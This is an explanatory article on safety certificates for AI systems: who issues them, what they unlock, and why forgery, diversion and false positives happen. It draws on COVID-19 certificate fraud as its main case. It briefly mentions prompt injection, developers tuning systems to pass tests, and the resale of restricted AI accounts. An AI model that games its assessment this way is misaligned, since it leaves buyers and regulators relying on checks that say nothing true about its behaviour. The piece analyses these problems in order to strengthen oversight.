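# Safety certificates for AI systems: forgery, pressure to deploy, exclusion and revocation

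## What is a status certificate, and what does one unlock for an AI system?

A status certificate is a record stating that its holder has some property, and other people accept the record as a reason to grant access or permission. Driving licences and vaccination cards are examples. Companies that build or sell AI have started to collect such certificates, and the European Union and California have passed laws about who may check an AI system and the consequences of the check.

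A certificate that unlocks something valuable gives people a reason to fake it, borrow it or get it without deserving it. Critics made this point during the COVID-19 pandemic about immunity passports, documents that would give extra freedom to people the issuer believed were immune. They also warned of discrimination against people without one. Both concerns might apply to certificates that determine whether an AI system goes on sale or who gets to use it, but there is little direct evidence. Nobody appears to have documented a counterfeit of an official certificate for deploying an AI system, and the EU's scheme does not yet bind the high-risk systems it targets. Much of the argument therefore relies on analogies with COVID-19 certificates, company security audits and product certification. The resale of restricted AI accounts is the closest to a direct case.

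### A traveller and a software company

Suppose a traveller lands at an airport in 2021 and shows a border guard a certificate that she has antibodies to the coronavirus. The health authority that tested her blood is the issuer, and she is the holder. The guard is the relying party, meaning whoever makes a decision based on the certificate. The certificate unlocks a privilege, which here is entry without quarantine.

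Few people ever did this with antibodies. Germany, the UK and Estonia took an interest in the idea, according to *What place should COVID-19 vaccine passports have in society?* (2021), which reports the conclusions of 17 experts convened by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. But there was too little evidence about natural immunity, and hardly any schemes came into use. Vaccine passports, which came next, have the same four roles.

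Suppose a company sells a customer-service chatbot to banks. A bank's purchasing department asks how the company keeps its AI under control, and the company shows its certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The issuer is a private certification body, the holder is the company, the relying party is the bank, and the privilege is the sale.

In both cases the relying party wants to know something a little different from what the issuer checked. The guard wants to know whether the traveller will infect anyone, but the laboratory only looked for antibodies. The experts at the Ada Lovelace Institute likewise argued that a vaccine passport makes sense only if the holder's status reveals the risk to other people, which the evidence on transmission did not show in February 2021. The bank wants to know whether the chatbot will give a customer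 ruinous advice, but the auditor looked at how the company assigns responsibility and records its decisions.

### When a label becomes a pass

The same experts divided a vaccine passport into three parts: health information, verification of identity (which connects the holder to that information), and authorisation, which allows or blocks some action. A vaccination card in a drawer provides only the health information. The same card, unchanged, works as a pass when a steward at a concert hall checks the name on it against an identity card and lets the visitor in.

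With AI, an audit report or a set of test results supplies the information, and something has to tie it to the particular company, model or product being sold. Then the buyer signs the contract, or a regulator allows the sale. An ISO certificate that sits unread on a company's website is a label, but it becomes a pass once a bank refuses to buy from any vendor without one, whatever the standard's drafters intended.

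Matching a certificate to its holder is harder for software than for people. A steward can compare a photograph with a person's face, but a customer using a chatbot online usually cannot see which version of the model is answering, and the vendor may swap it overnight.

### Four ways a certificate can mislead

A *counterfeit certificate* is one that the named issuer never authorised, such as a home-made vaccination card or a PDF with a certification body's logo pasted onto it.

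An *improperly issued certificate* comes from a real issuer that did not carry out the required check. For example, a nurse might record an injection she never gave, or an auditor might sign without opening the files. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy practices. TRUSTe said that it verified the sites' privacy policies, but often it did not check them. Research from 2009, cited in the paper, found that websites with TRUSTe certification were less trustworthy than websites without it. The likely reason is adverse selection, in which less trustworthy sites seek certification because they have more to gain from it.

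A *diverted certificate* is genuine but is used by someone other than the party it was issued to. For example, a traveller might borrow his brother's phone to show the certificate on it at the border, or a researcher with special access to a restricted model might sell the login. An AI system can also hold a certificate, so a vendor who presents the certificate issued to last year's model for this year's model is arguably diverting it too.

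A *false positive* is a certificate holder who passes an honest check without having the certified property. The World Health Organization warned that there was too little evidence about antibodies to guarantee the accuracy of an immunity passport, so even a perfectly run laboratory could have certified people who could still catch and spread the virus. The problem is serious for AI. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. People also use systems in ways that no assessor foresaw, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

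All four may look the same to a border guard or a bank, since the paperwork is in order each time, but they need different remedies. An issuer can sign certificates digitally with a secret number, its signing key, so that others can check who issued them. This stops most counterfeits but doesn't help with the lazy auditor, whose signature is real. An identity check catches the borrowed phone, and only a better test reduces false positives.

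### What AI certificates unlock now

Anda Bologa writes for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The standards organisations ISO and IEC published this standard in December 2023. A company that wants the certificate must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Private certification bodies do the audits, not ISO, and a second standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these bodies. National accreditation services may vet them in turn. The UK's service accredited the British Standards Institution for this work in January 2026.

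The certificate wins the confidence of nervous corporate customers, but Bologa says bluntly that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. It may also cover only parts of a company's AI operations, as it does at AWS, Google and Microsoft.

AIUC-1 assesses the product more directly. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. It has more than 50 controls against agent-specific dangers such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes an annual audit with technical retests every quarter. The vendor decides which agent to submit, and the standard does not define "agent". AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because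 it sells the insurance that its certificate makes available.

California's SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which a state agency will designate independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one (enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page). From 2029, a companion law will bar unregistered auditors from carrying out AI compliance audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

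Finally, some AI companies offer verified access tiers, which give vetted users fewer restrictions or stronger models.

#### The European route to a CE mark

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, makes a certificate a legal condition of selling "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can borrow money, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which deal with bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The provider then attaches a CE mark, in digital form if the product is purely digital. A system with the mark can move freely within the EU's internal market, and member states should not put unjustified obstacles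 in its way, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

A system's use determines who assesses it. The Act's Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them the provider assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that this procedure, called "internal control", involves no outside body. It applies to CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring. The Commission can later move these areas to outside assessment, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

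The eighth area is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. Here the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that carry a legal presumption of compliance) or, where the Commission has issued them, common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. This condition is currently hard to meet, because only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to an updated version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Unless the others arrive in time, or the Commission issues common specifications, biometric systems will need an outside assessor. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot replace the missing standards, because it concerns general management and carries no legal presumption of compliance.

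AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in that law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets manufacturers keep any option the product law gives them to follow harmonised standards instead of using an outside assessor. To use that option, they must also apply standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Adding an AI safety component to a product does not by itself require an outside assessment. Machinery no longer follows this route, and its own safety regulation will cover the AI requirements instead.

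The amendment also delayed the obligations, because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Those for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A grace period also lets a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date keep selling the same type and model without further certification until it significantly changes the design. So for some time, AI systems with the CE mark will be on the market alongside legal systems without it.

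In self-assessment, the provider fills two of the four roles, issuer and holder. Under *Article 48 CE marking*, a notified body's identification number follows the CE mark if that body took part in the assessment. A self-assessed system has no such number, and a sceptical customer has no independent issuer to contact. A counterfeiter would have very little to forge, so the danger is improper issue, where a company attaches the mark without doing the assessment.

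| Certificate or status | Issuer | What the issuer checks | Privilege | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Private certification body | The company's process for managing AI risks | Customers' trust, and sales | No |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, using evidence from an auditor it accredits | Safeguards and behaviour of an agent that the vendor selects | Sales, and access to insurance for AI agents | No |
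| CE mark, seven Annex III areas (e.g. hiring, credit, exams) | The provider itself | The AI Act's high-risk requirements | Sale and free movement in the EU | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| CE mark, biometrics | The provider if it fully applies the standards or specifications, otherwise with a notified body | The same requirements | The same | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| CE mark, AI in regulated products | The provider or a notified body, depending on the product law | The same requirements, with those of the product law | The same | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
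| Verification in California | Organisation that the state designates | Risks of a system or model, and the controls needed to comply with state law | Evidence that a court may weigh in a lawsuit over harm | No |
| Verified access tier | The AI provider | Typically the user's identity and purpose | Stronger models or fewer restrictions | Generally no: the provider sets the condition |

### Company, model, system and user

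The entries in the table certify different things, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion. In the example of the bank's chatbot, the ISO certificate covers the company that sells it. The chatbot runs on a language model, probably from another company, and that model may have been tested for dangerous abilities. AIUC-1 and the CE mark apply to the deployed system, meaning the model together with its instructions, its data and any tools it can use. Access tiers depend on vetting the user.

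None of these guarantees the next. A well-run company can ship a bad chatbot. A model that behaved well in testing, when it could only write text, may do real damage once the vendor connects it to the bank's payment system. And a user's trustworthiness gives no information about the model, which is presumably why the provider restricted it.

For this reason Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an AIUC-1 audit covered, and to ask whether the vendor holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification. EU law addresses the same problem by requiring a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. But if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so the certified system may lawfully come to differ somewhat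 from the one that was assessed.

### Certificates that agents could show one another

So far, the party relying on a certificate has always been a person or an institution. Chan and colleagues propose certificates that AI agents would present to other agents, and to the websites and people they deal with. They want to certify an *instance*, a smaller unit than a deployed product, which consists of the model plus the tools, memory and interaction history it has when working for one user. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently, so certifying the model, or the company behind it, may reveal little about how either instance behaves. Certification of companies could fail altogether if many users modify and run their own agents.

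The proposal has three parts. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to a driver, though the name need not be public. A certificate contains a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use, how capable it is after any modifications, how much it may do without human approval, or how it handles sensitive information. The agent's user, the company deploying it or an outside auditor could make the claim. An agent ID is a unique identifier with the certificates attached.

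Suppose a purchasing agent is negotiating with a supplier's agent and would get a better deal by revealing its client's budget. It first asks for a certificate showing that the other agent deletes confidential figures after use. The supplier's agent presents its ID, and the purchasing agent checks who issued the certificate, whether the issuer has since withdrawn it, and whether it belongs to the instance it is negotiating with. If all three checks pass, it reveals the budget. In this case the relying party is software, and the privilege is access to information.

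If enough agents refused to deal with uncertified strangers, developers would have a reason to build in the safeguards. Web browsers already warn people away from sites without a secure connection, and Chan and colleagues envision something similar. A certificate is unnecessary when the other side can judge the work directly; for example, a customer can test code bought from an agent.

This is still a research agenda, and its limitations section covers most of the ways a certificate can mislead. Certifiers might be incompetent or captured, or might issue certificates without checking anything, as TRUSTe often did. Thieves could steal an agent's ID. Cryptography can deal with spoofed identifiers but cannot prevent false positives, and Chan and colleagues warn of a false sense of security if nobody can give meaningful guarantees about an agent's behaviour. They write that it may be difficult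 to usefully bound whether an agent will ever break a safety rule, and they would limit certificates to claims about what can feasibly be known. Even some of those claims would be hard to check. To measure what a modified agent can do, an assessor would probably have to read the log of its behaviour, and how to do this while protecting the user's privacy is an open problem. They also leave open when an issuer should withdraw a certificate, since a claim about an agent's future behaviour may go out of date the longer the agent runs.

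## When does a false certificate pay?

A company that wants the privilege a certificate grants can get a false certificate, apply honestly or go without. The most profitable choice depends on six quantities. V is the value of the privilege, c the price of a false certificate, p the chance that somebody detects the fraud, and F the penalty that follows. An honest application costs h and has a chance s of success.

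A cheat who gets away with it keeps the privilege. One who doesn't loses it and pays the penalty too, and the price of the false certificate is gone either way. On average, cheating therefore yields

(1 − p)V − c − pF

An honest application yields sV − h, and staying out yields nothing.

Here is an invented example, in thousands of dollars. A software vendor needs a certificate to win a contract worth 1,000 in profit. An honest application costs 60 and succeeds 70% of the time, so its expected value is 0.7 × 1,000 − 60 = 640. A false certificate costs 15, but a vendor caught using one loses the profit and pays a penalty of 500. If the probability of being caught is p, the expected value of cheating is 985 − 1,500p, which is more than 640 when p is below 23%.

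The applicants with the most to gain from a false certificate are the ones the check is meant to keep out. A second vendor has a product that cannot pass. It would lose the 60 by applying honestly, so the best it can do without cheating is to stay out and earn nothing. Cheating is therefore profitable for it up to a detection rate of about 66%. If issuers and customers catch 40% of fakes, the first vendor applies honestly and the second one cheats.

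### What moves the threshold

The table shows the detection rate below which cheating pays when one or two of the invented numbers change.

| Assumption | Vendor with a 70% chance of passing | Vendor that cannot pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 23% | 66% |
| Privilege worth 3,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Privilege worth 3,000, penalty 1,500 | 21% | 66% |
| Honest application costs 300 | 39% | 66% |
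| False certificate costs 115 | 16% | 59% |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 17% | 49% |

Tripling the privilege has little effect on the first vendor's threshold, because a bigger contract also increases the reward for honesty. The second vendor can't win the bigger contract honestly, so its threshold rises sharply. If the privilege keeps growing while the penalty stays fixed, the first vendor's threshold approaches 30% and the second's approaches 100%. A regulator can reverse most of this increase by making the penalty grow with the privilege.

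Another option is to shrink the privilege that a certificate gives. V, the gap between having a certificate and lacking one, falls if uncertified people can still do most of what they want. In *Immunity certification for COVID-19*, Voo, Reis and colleagues (2020) thought that keeping the benefits open to people without certificates might be the best way to deter people from catching the virus on purpose to earn one. The same logic applies to forgery. For an AI product, this might mean letting the vendor sell an uncertified version with fewer powers.

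Expensive honest applications also encourage fraud. Once an application costs 700, the first vendor expects no gain from applying honestly and has as much reason to cheat as the second. Drawing on management research, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) advise in *AI Certification* that assessments should not be so onerous that qualified applicants stay away. They also want failing an assessment to hurt an applicant's reputation or business, so that applicants actually meet the criteria. These aims conflict somewhat. If an honest failure cost the first vendor 200, its application would be worth only 580, and cheating would pay up to 27%. A penalty only for fraud would not reduce the value of an honest application.

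### Catching more cheats or punishing them harder

The model is related to one by the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from the offence than from other uses of their time and resources. The number of offences then depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment and what people could earn legally.

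In Becker's formula, though, offenders keep their gains when caught. If that were true of certificates, the vendor that cannot pass would cheat even if certain to be caught, because it would still be 485 ahead after paying for the fake and the penalty. Real cases fall in between. The vendor loses the whole privilege if a customer discovers the fraud before signing the contract, but may lose very little of it if the discovery comes two years later.

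Losing the privilege also changes the choice between catching more cheats and punishing them harder. Becker noted that judges commonly believe certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment. In his model, this is true only if offenders like risk. If a cheat who is caught also loses the privilege, it is true even for a company that is indifferent to risk. In the example, raising the detection rate by a tenth hurts the cheat three times as much as raising the penalty by a tenth.

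Detection costs money, however, and Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, society would save money by catching very few of them and imposing very large fines. At a detection rate of 10%, the penalty needed to deter the vendor that cannot pass is 8,850, nearly nine times the value of the contract. A small company would go bankrupt long before paying it in full.

*An Introduction to the Economics of Fake Degrees* (Grolleau, Lakhal and Mzoughi, 2008) applies Becker's reasoning to bought credentials. The buyer it describes compares the cost of a real degree with the price of a fake one plus the expected penalty, and also loses the extra earnings if caught. The paper puts the usual price of a fake master's degree or doctorate at $100 to $5,000, with an average of about $1,000. In one case it cites, six teachers in Liberia with bought degrees each collected between $2,300 and $7,200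 in extra pay, so even the smallest gain was more than twice the average price.

### An experiment with driving licences

Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for AI certificates, but an experiment has tested what happens when a licence becomes more valuable. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) followed 822 people who wanted a driving licence in Delhi. One group, chosen at random, was offered a bonus of 2,000 rupees, roughly a third of a month's pay, for getting the licence within 31 days of a learner's permit. The legal minimum was 30 days. Another group got free driving lessons, and a comparison group got neither.

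The bonus produced many more licences, mostly for people who could not drive. The bonus group was 28 percentage points more likely to get a licence than the comparison group, where 37% succeeded. The researchers then gave licence holders a surprise driving test, which they failed if they knew so little about the car that the examiner refused to take them on the road. In the bonus group 69% failed, compared with 61% in the comparison group and 11% in the lesson group. The difference between the bonus and comparison groups was not statistically significant.

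Most applicants hired an agent, who dealt with the officials for them. Only 12% of those who used an agent took the official driving test. Among people who started by taking it, about 35% failed, and good drivers failed as often as bad ones. In the model, s was about 0.65 whatever the applicant's skill, so learning to drive did not improve the odds of passing. *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, the published version of the study, found that the bonus group was also more likely to make extralegal payments.

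The experiment does not completely isolate V. Anyone who failed the official test had to wait a week to retake it and would miss the bonus deadline, so the bonus increased both the value of success and the loss from an honest failure. A company with a fixed launch date is in a similar position.

The researchers also sent actors to the agents. Agents quoted the same price to actors who couldn't drive as to anyone else, but often turned away actors without proof of age or address. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials bend the rules their supervisors cannot cross-check. Grolleau and colleagues likewise expect fake degrees to be more common in services whose quality customers can't judge.

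Many claims about AI concern properties that outsiders cannot identify without inside information, such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system. Cihon and colleagues call these properties "Potemkin attributes". If the Delhi pattern carries over, people will fake claims about them before they fake a company's registered address.

### Penalties that nobody enforces

A penalty does not deter fraud if the issuer never looks for it. According to *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), the privacy certifier TRUSTe had reported only two revocations in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The sites paid TRUSTe for their certificates, so strictness would have cost it money in the short run. When p is close to zero, a false claim yields almost the full V − c.

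Edelman measured the adverse selection among TRUSTe's members by using automated tests to check about half a million sites for spam, spyware and similar problems. Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified ones. BBBOnLine's rival privacy seal had stricter entry requirements, and only 3 of its 287 sites failed. These numbers are too small to prove that the seal identified better sites, but there was no sign that it attracted worse ones.

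TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding when it first circulated, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This shows that TRUSTe did some checking. But a certificate is informative only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones, and an overall rejection rate does not show whether they do. Edelman's tests have a weakness too, because they penalised behaviour that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also sat on the advisory board of the firm that supplied the data.

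### Why well-known companies and anonymous sellers would cheat differently

So far we have treated c, p and F as the same for everyone, but they depend on who is cheating and how. A famous AI developer would be foolish to forge a certificate. Its customers have lawyers who can call the issuer, its rivals would enjoy exposing it, and the scandal would damage the rest of its business. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a 90% chance of being caught and would lose 5,000 if it were. It would then lose 4,415 on average by forging a certificate for a privilege worth 1,000.

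The same developer has subtler options, such as choosing a lenient auditor, lobbying for a softer standard, submitting only its best-behaved product or tuning the system to the test. The result is an improperly issued certificate or a false positive, and a signature check won't catch either. Bad intent is hard to prove, and some of these tactics are legal. If they cost 200 and carry a 10% risk of a 500 penalty, they yield 650, slightly more than the 640 from an honest application in the original example. Developers that the EU's AI Act allows to assess themselves don't need to persuade an issuer at all.

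An anonymous reseller cannot do any of this, because it has no audit budget and no influence over a standards committee. But it has little reputation to lose, and after a ban it can reopen under another name, so F is close to zero. Counterfeits and borrowed accounts therefore suit it. If access to a restricted model is worth 20 to the reseller and a borrowed account costs 1, the reseller profits on average even when the provider catches half of such accounts. Forged COVID-19 certificates and restricted AI accounts have both had black-market prices, so c is probably the easiest of the six quantities to observe.

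This argument rests on incentives, and the evidence for it is indirect. *Fake It Till You Make It*, a study of restaurant reviews on Yelp, used reviews that the site's filter had marked as suspicious as a proxy for fraud. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to cheat, and chains were less likely. The journal version found support in separate data on businesses caught in a Yelp sting. However, chains also benefit less from Yelp, so their restraint may reflect a smaller V instead of a greater fear of exposure. The study measures how much businesses cheat, but not whether well-known ones switch to other methods.

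### Scruples, ignorance and a falling price of trust

The model also assumes that people cheat whenever it pays, but most people in laboratory experiments don't. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants. In a typical study, each participant privately rolls a die or tosses a coin and earns more for reporting a better result. Nobody can catch an individual liar, yet participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes as much as 500-fold did not change this.

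Scruples have the same effect as a higher c. In the original example with a detection rate of 10%, cheating is worth 835 to the first vendor and honesty is worth 640, so the vendor stays honest if it would pay more than 195 to avoid being a fraud. But Abeler and colleagues left out studies in which people could choose to take part after learning the rules. Because people can choose whether to enter a market for false certificates, it will attract those with the fewest scruples. Companies can also divide the work so that no employee has to tell an outright lie.

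In their own experiments, Abeler and colleagues found that people care about looking honest as well as being honest. When the best result went from 10% to 60% of draws, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. A lie is less conspicuous when many people are truthfully saying the same thing. By analogy, a false certificate might be more tempting once most of an industry holds a real one.

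Some holders of false certificates do not know the certificates are false. Grolleau and colleagues describe diploma mills that set a little coursework and display approval from bogus accreditors, so that some students believe their degrees are genuine. A small AI vendor could similarly pay a plausible consultancy for an audit without realising it is worthless. Penalties cannot deter a buyer who thinks they have applied honestly, but they can still deter the seller.

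Finally, V changes as fraud spreads. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so the good reputation of a seal's first members can protect bad ones who join later. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 failed his tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, though he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. Grolleau and colleagues consider employers who know about the fraud but still cannot tell a weak college from a diploma mill. These employers pay graduates of both the same average wage, so the honest graduates earn less than they should. Some prospective students then aim for a better college, and others buy a fake degree.

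## How were COVID-19 certificates forged and misused?

In May 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, the legal scholar Alexandra Phelan warned that immunity passports would give people "a perverse incentive" to seek out infection. She also expected corruption, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *From Immunity Passports to Vaccination Certificates for COVID-19* (2020). Voo and colleagues shared her concern about deliberate infection, and that December they added that a black market in counterfeits might develop. To prevent forgery, they wanted licensed laboratories to confirm test results, and issuers to link each result to the holder's biometric data or a protected digital identity.

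Most schemes ended up certifying vaccination, a negative test or recovery from infection, instead of antibodies alone. By March 2022, EU countries had issued 1.15 billion vaccination certificates, 511 million test certificates and 55 million recovery certificates, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022). Phelan had viewed vaccination certificates more favourably because they encourage people to get vaccinated instead of infected. But people who refused the vaccine still wanted the privileges, and a black market in certificates appeared.

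### How the EU certificate worked

The EU Digital COVID Certificate was a QR code, on paper or on a phone, with a digital signature inside it. Each issuer's signing key had a matching public key, which anyone could use to check a signature but not to make one.

Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 vaccination certificates in the Darkweb*, describe the process, which went roughly as follows:

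1. A worker at a vaccination centre entered the person's name and date of birth, the vaccine, the date and the number of doses. The software computed a hash of this record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The software sent the fingerprint to a national server, which stored the signing keys of all the country's issuers. The server signed it with the key of the health body in charge of that centre.
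3. The centre's software compressed the record and the signature and turned them into a QR code.
4. Each country shared its issuers' public keys through an EU gateway. Checking apps across the EU downloaded the current list every 24 hours.
5. At the door of a restaurant, the app scanned the code, unpacked the record and tested the signature against the public keys stored on the phone.

The last step needed no internet connection, and the issuing country never learned that anyone had checked the certificate. A forger who changed the name in someone else's code would be caught at once because the signature would no longer match.

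However, the signature could not prove that anyone had been vaccinated. The code also contained no photograph, so the person at the door still had to ask for an identity document.

### Fraud at the point of issue

An EU official insisted to the journalist Katherine Dunn that nobody could tamper with the digital certificate, but said that people might falsify the documents used to obtain one (*‘It’s huge’: Inside the black market for counterfeit COVID vaccine passports*, 2021).

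In Germany, forgers often faked paper vaccination booklets. Police in North Rhine-Westphalia complained that the booklets had no security features, according to PTA IN LOVE's *Gefälschte Impfpässe in NRW*, a report on a website for pharmacy staff. Pharmacies converted the booklets into digital certificates, and most of the fakes in Bremen turned up there, according to Senat Bremen's *Gefälschte Impfausweise* (2022). Polizei Sachsen-Anhalt's *Fälschungsverdächtige Impf-Nachweise*, a police leaflet, warned that no check could detect the forgery after the conversion. It advised staff to look for clues such as the wrong interval between two doses.

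For a while, German law did little to discourage the use of forged vaccination booklets. In October 2021 a court in Osnabrück held that a man who had shown one at a pharmacy to get a digital certificate had committed no crime, so F, in the terms of the previous section, was zero. Fritsch (2023), in *Gefälschte Impfausweise und die Änderung der §§ 275, 277-279 StGB*, explains that the existing offences had gaps, which parliament moved to close in November 2021.

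People who had help from a corrupt health worker did not need a forged vaccination booklet. U4's *Covid-19 vaccine certificates* (2021), from an anti-corruption research centre, describes a Greek doctor who denied that COVID-19 was real and gave fake injections so that like-minded friends could get certificates. It also describes people in France selling real certificates that had allegedly come from health workers with access to the official databases. French authorities detained a doctor on suspicion of selling at least 220 passes, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Faux passes sanitaires*. In Munich, police arrested two people over hundreds of false QR codes and seized almost €100,000 in cash and cryptocurrency. One of them was a pharmacy employee, according to the headline of PTA IN LOVE's *Gefälschte Impfausweise*.

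Other fraudsters stole health workers' logins. Investigators in Metz believed a gang had taken pharmacists' credentials from the website of their professional body and used them to create 5,000 to 10,000 passes. The gang made about €2 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *182 000 faux passes sanitaires générés depuis leur instauration*. That is €200 to €400 per pass.

Some countries already required yellow fever cards from travellers before the pandemic. The rapid review *Behavioural responses to Covid-19 health certification* reports that Nigeria and other countries introduced machine-readable cards in December 2018 because of counterfeits, but that people could still get one without evidence of vaccination. Zimbabwe protected its yellow fever cards with a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter but doesn't show whether a vaccination or test took place. U4 calls the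 results promising, but adds that private laboratories in the same country were issuing fake COVID-19 certificates.

The table sets out which kinds of fraud a signature check could stop.

| What the cheat does | Type of false certificate | Does the signature check catch it? | What else might? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a QR code or makes one without a key | Counterfeit | Yes | – |
| Shows a forged paper card at a door where nobody scans | Counterfeit | No, there is no signature | A call to the clinic |
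| Exchanges a forged paper card for a digital certificate | False positive, based on a counterfeit card | No | Comparing the card with clinic records |
| Pays a health worker to record an injection | Improperly issued | No | Auditing the issuer, for example its vaccine stocks |
| Uses a health worker's stolen login | Counterfeit with a valid signature | No | Stronger logins, and alerts for unusual activity |
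| Shows another person's code | Diverted | No | An identity check |

In September 2021, people shared the leaked QR code from French president Emmanuel Macron's health pass on social media, according to The Connexion's *France and Poland open probe into Hitler and Spongebob health passes*. A stranger could have used it wherever staff scanned codes without checking names. France later raised the fixed fine for passing on a genuine pass for fraudulent use from €135 to €1,000, according to a table published by the Ministère de la Justice (2022).

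Digital signatures did not help where officials relied on paper or did not scan certificates. Travellers arrived at airports in the UK and Dubai with fake negative test results, and sellers offered fake results at border crossings in Central America. U4 adds that corrupt border officials in Central America could use the new requirements to demand higher "fees" from migrants. This was close to the corruption Phelan had predicted, except that these officials checked certificates rather than issuing them.

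### Valid certificates for Adolf Hitler and SpongeBob

In late October 2021, a seller on a hacker forum offered working EU certificates in any name for €300. When the Dutch broadcaster RTL contacted the seller, the seller provided a French QR code for Adolf Hitler, born on 1 January 1900, as proof. Codes for Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob soon followed, according to Republika's *Mickey Mouse and Hitler got Covid certificates following cyber attacks* (2021). The Irish Times' *Covid pass for double-jabbed ‘Adolf Hitler’ subject of Dutch inquiry* reported that the official Dutch app accepted the Hitler code and that Dutch authorities opened an inquiry.

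The signatures were real. Most of the strange certificates carried signatures made with North Macedonian keys, and others with French or Polish ones, according to a blog post written at the time, Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it*. The post considers two explanations. Someone might have stolen the signing keys, in which case they could produce unlimited certificates with any contents, and nobody could list all the fakes. Or someone might have got into a system that issued certificates, in which case the authorities could stop them by shutting it down. (A later section covers how the certificates already in circulation could be withdrawn.)

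The European Commission soon favoured the second explanation. On 29 October it stated that the keys were safe and that somebody with valid credentials for a national IT system, or somebody misusing such credentials, had apparently generated the certificates. The Connexion reported that experts suspected unprotected web portals in North Macedonia, and the authorities took the Macedonian portal offline. North Macedonia's health ministry said that outsiders had generated four false certificates, and it told citizens to download new ones. This instruction is consistent with either explanation, because a country that had lost its signing key would have to replace its certificates, but mass replacement can also be the simplest way to recover from a break-in.

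Official accounts were not entirely consistent about whether private keys had leaked. Minutes from the eHealth Network (2022), which brings together national health authorities, record a Commission update on 8 November 2021 that mentioned "a leak of private keys" among several high-profile incidents, but "no security breach as such". In March 2022, the Commission reported that it had found no reason to believe any keys had been compromised. The later account is probably better, because the Commission had checked with member states by then and the minutes only briefly summarise a meeting. However, the Commission had an interest in defending its system, and its report does not explain where the certificates with French and Polish signatures came from. France and Poland opened investigations, and The Connexion suggested that a health professional might have been involved.

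People noticed these certificates because the names on them were ridiculous. A certificate made the same way for a plausible name would have gone unnoticed.

### What sellers offered on the dark web

In October 2021, Georgoulias and colleagues found 17 marketplaces and 10 independent vendor shops offering certificates on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. An earlier study, with data up to April, had found five such platforms. Prices ranged from $39 to almost $2,800 for a British package with both a paper card and a digital certificate.

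Many sellers displayed a sample certificate to prove they could deliver. The researchers scanned some of these with the official French and Danish apps. One shop, which charged €250 per certificate with discounts for two or three, displayed a code for a fictional person that both apps accepted. The shop's video showed many more codes, apparently all registered in Italy, and every one the researchers managed to scan was valid. Another shop asked $450 for French certificates. Its sample also worked, although it recorded "1 of 1" doses of the Pfizer vaccine, which normally required two. The researchers could not match this certificate to a living person.

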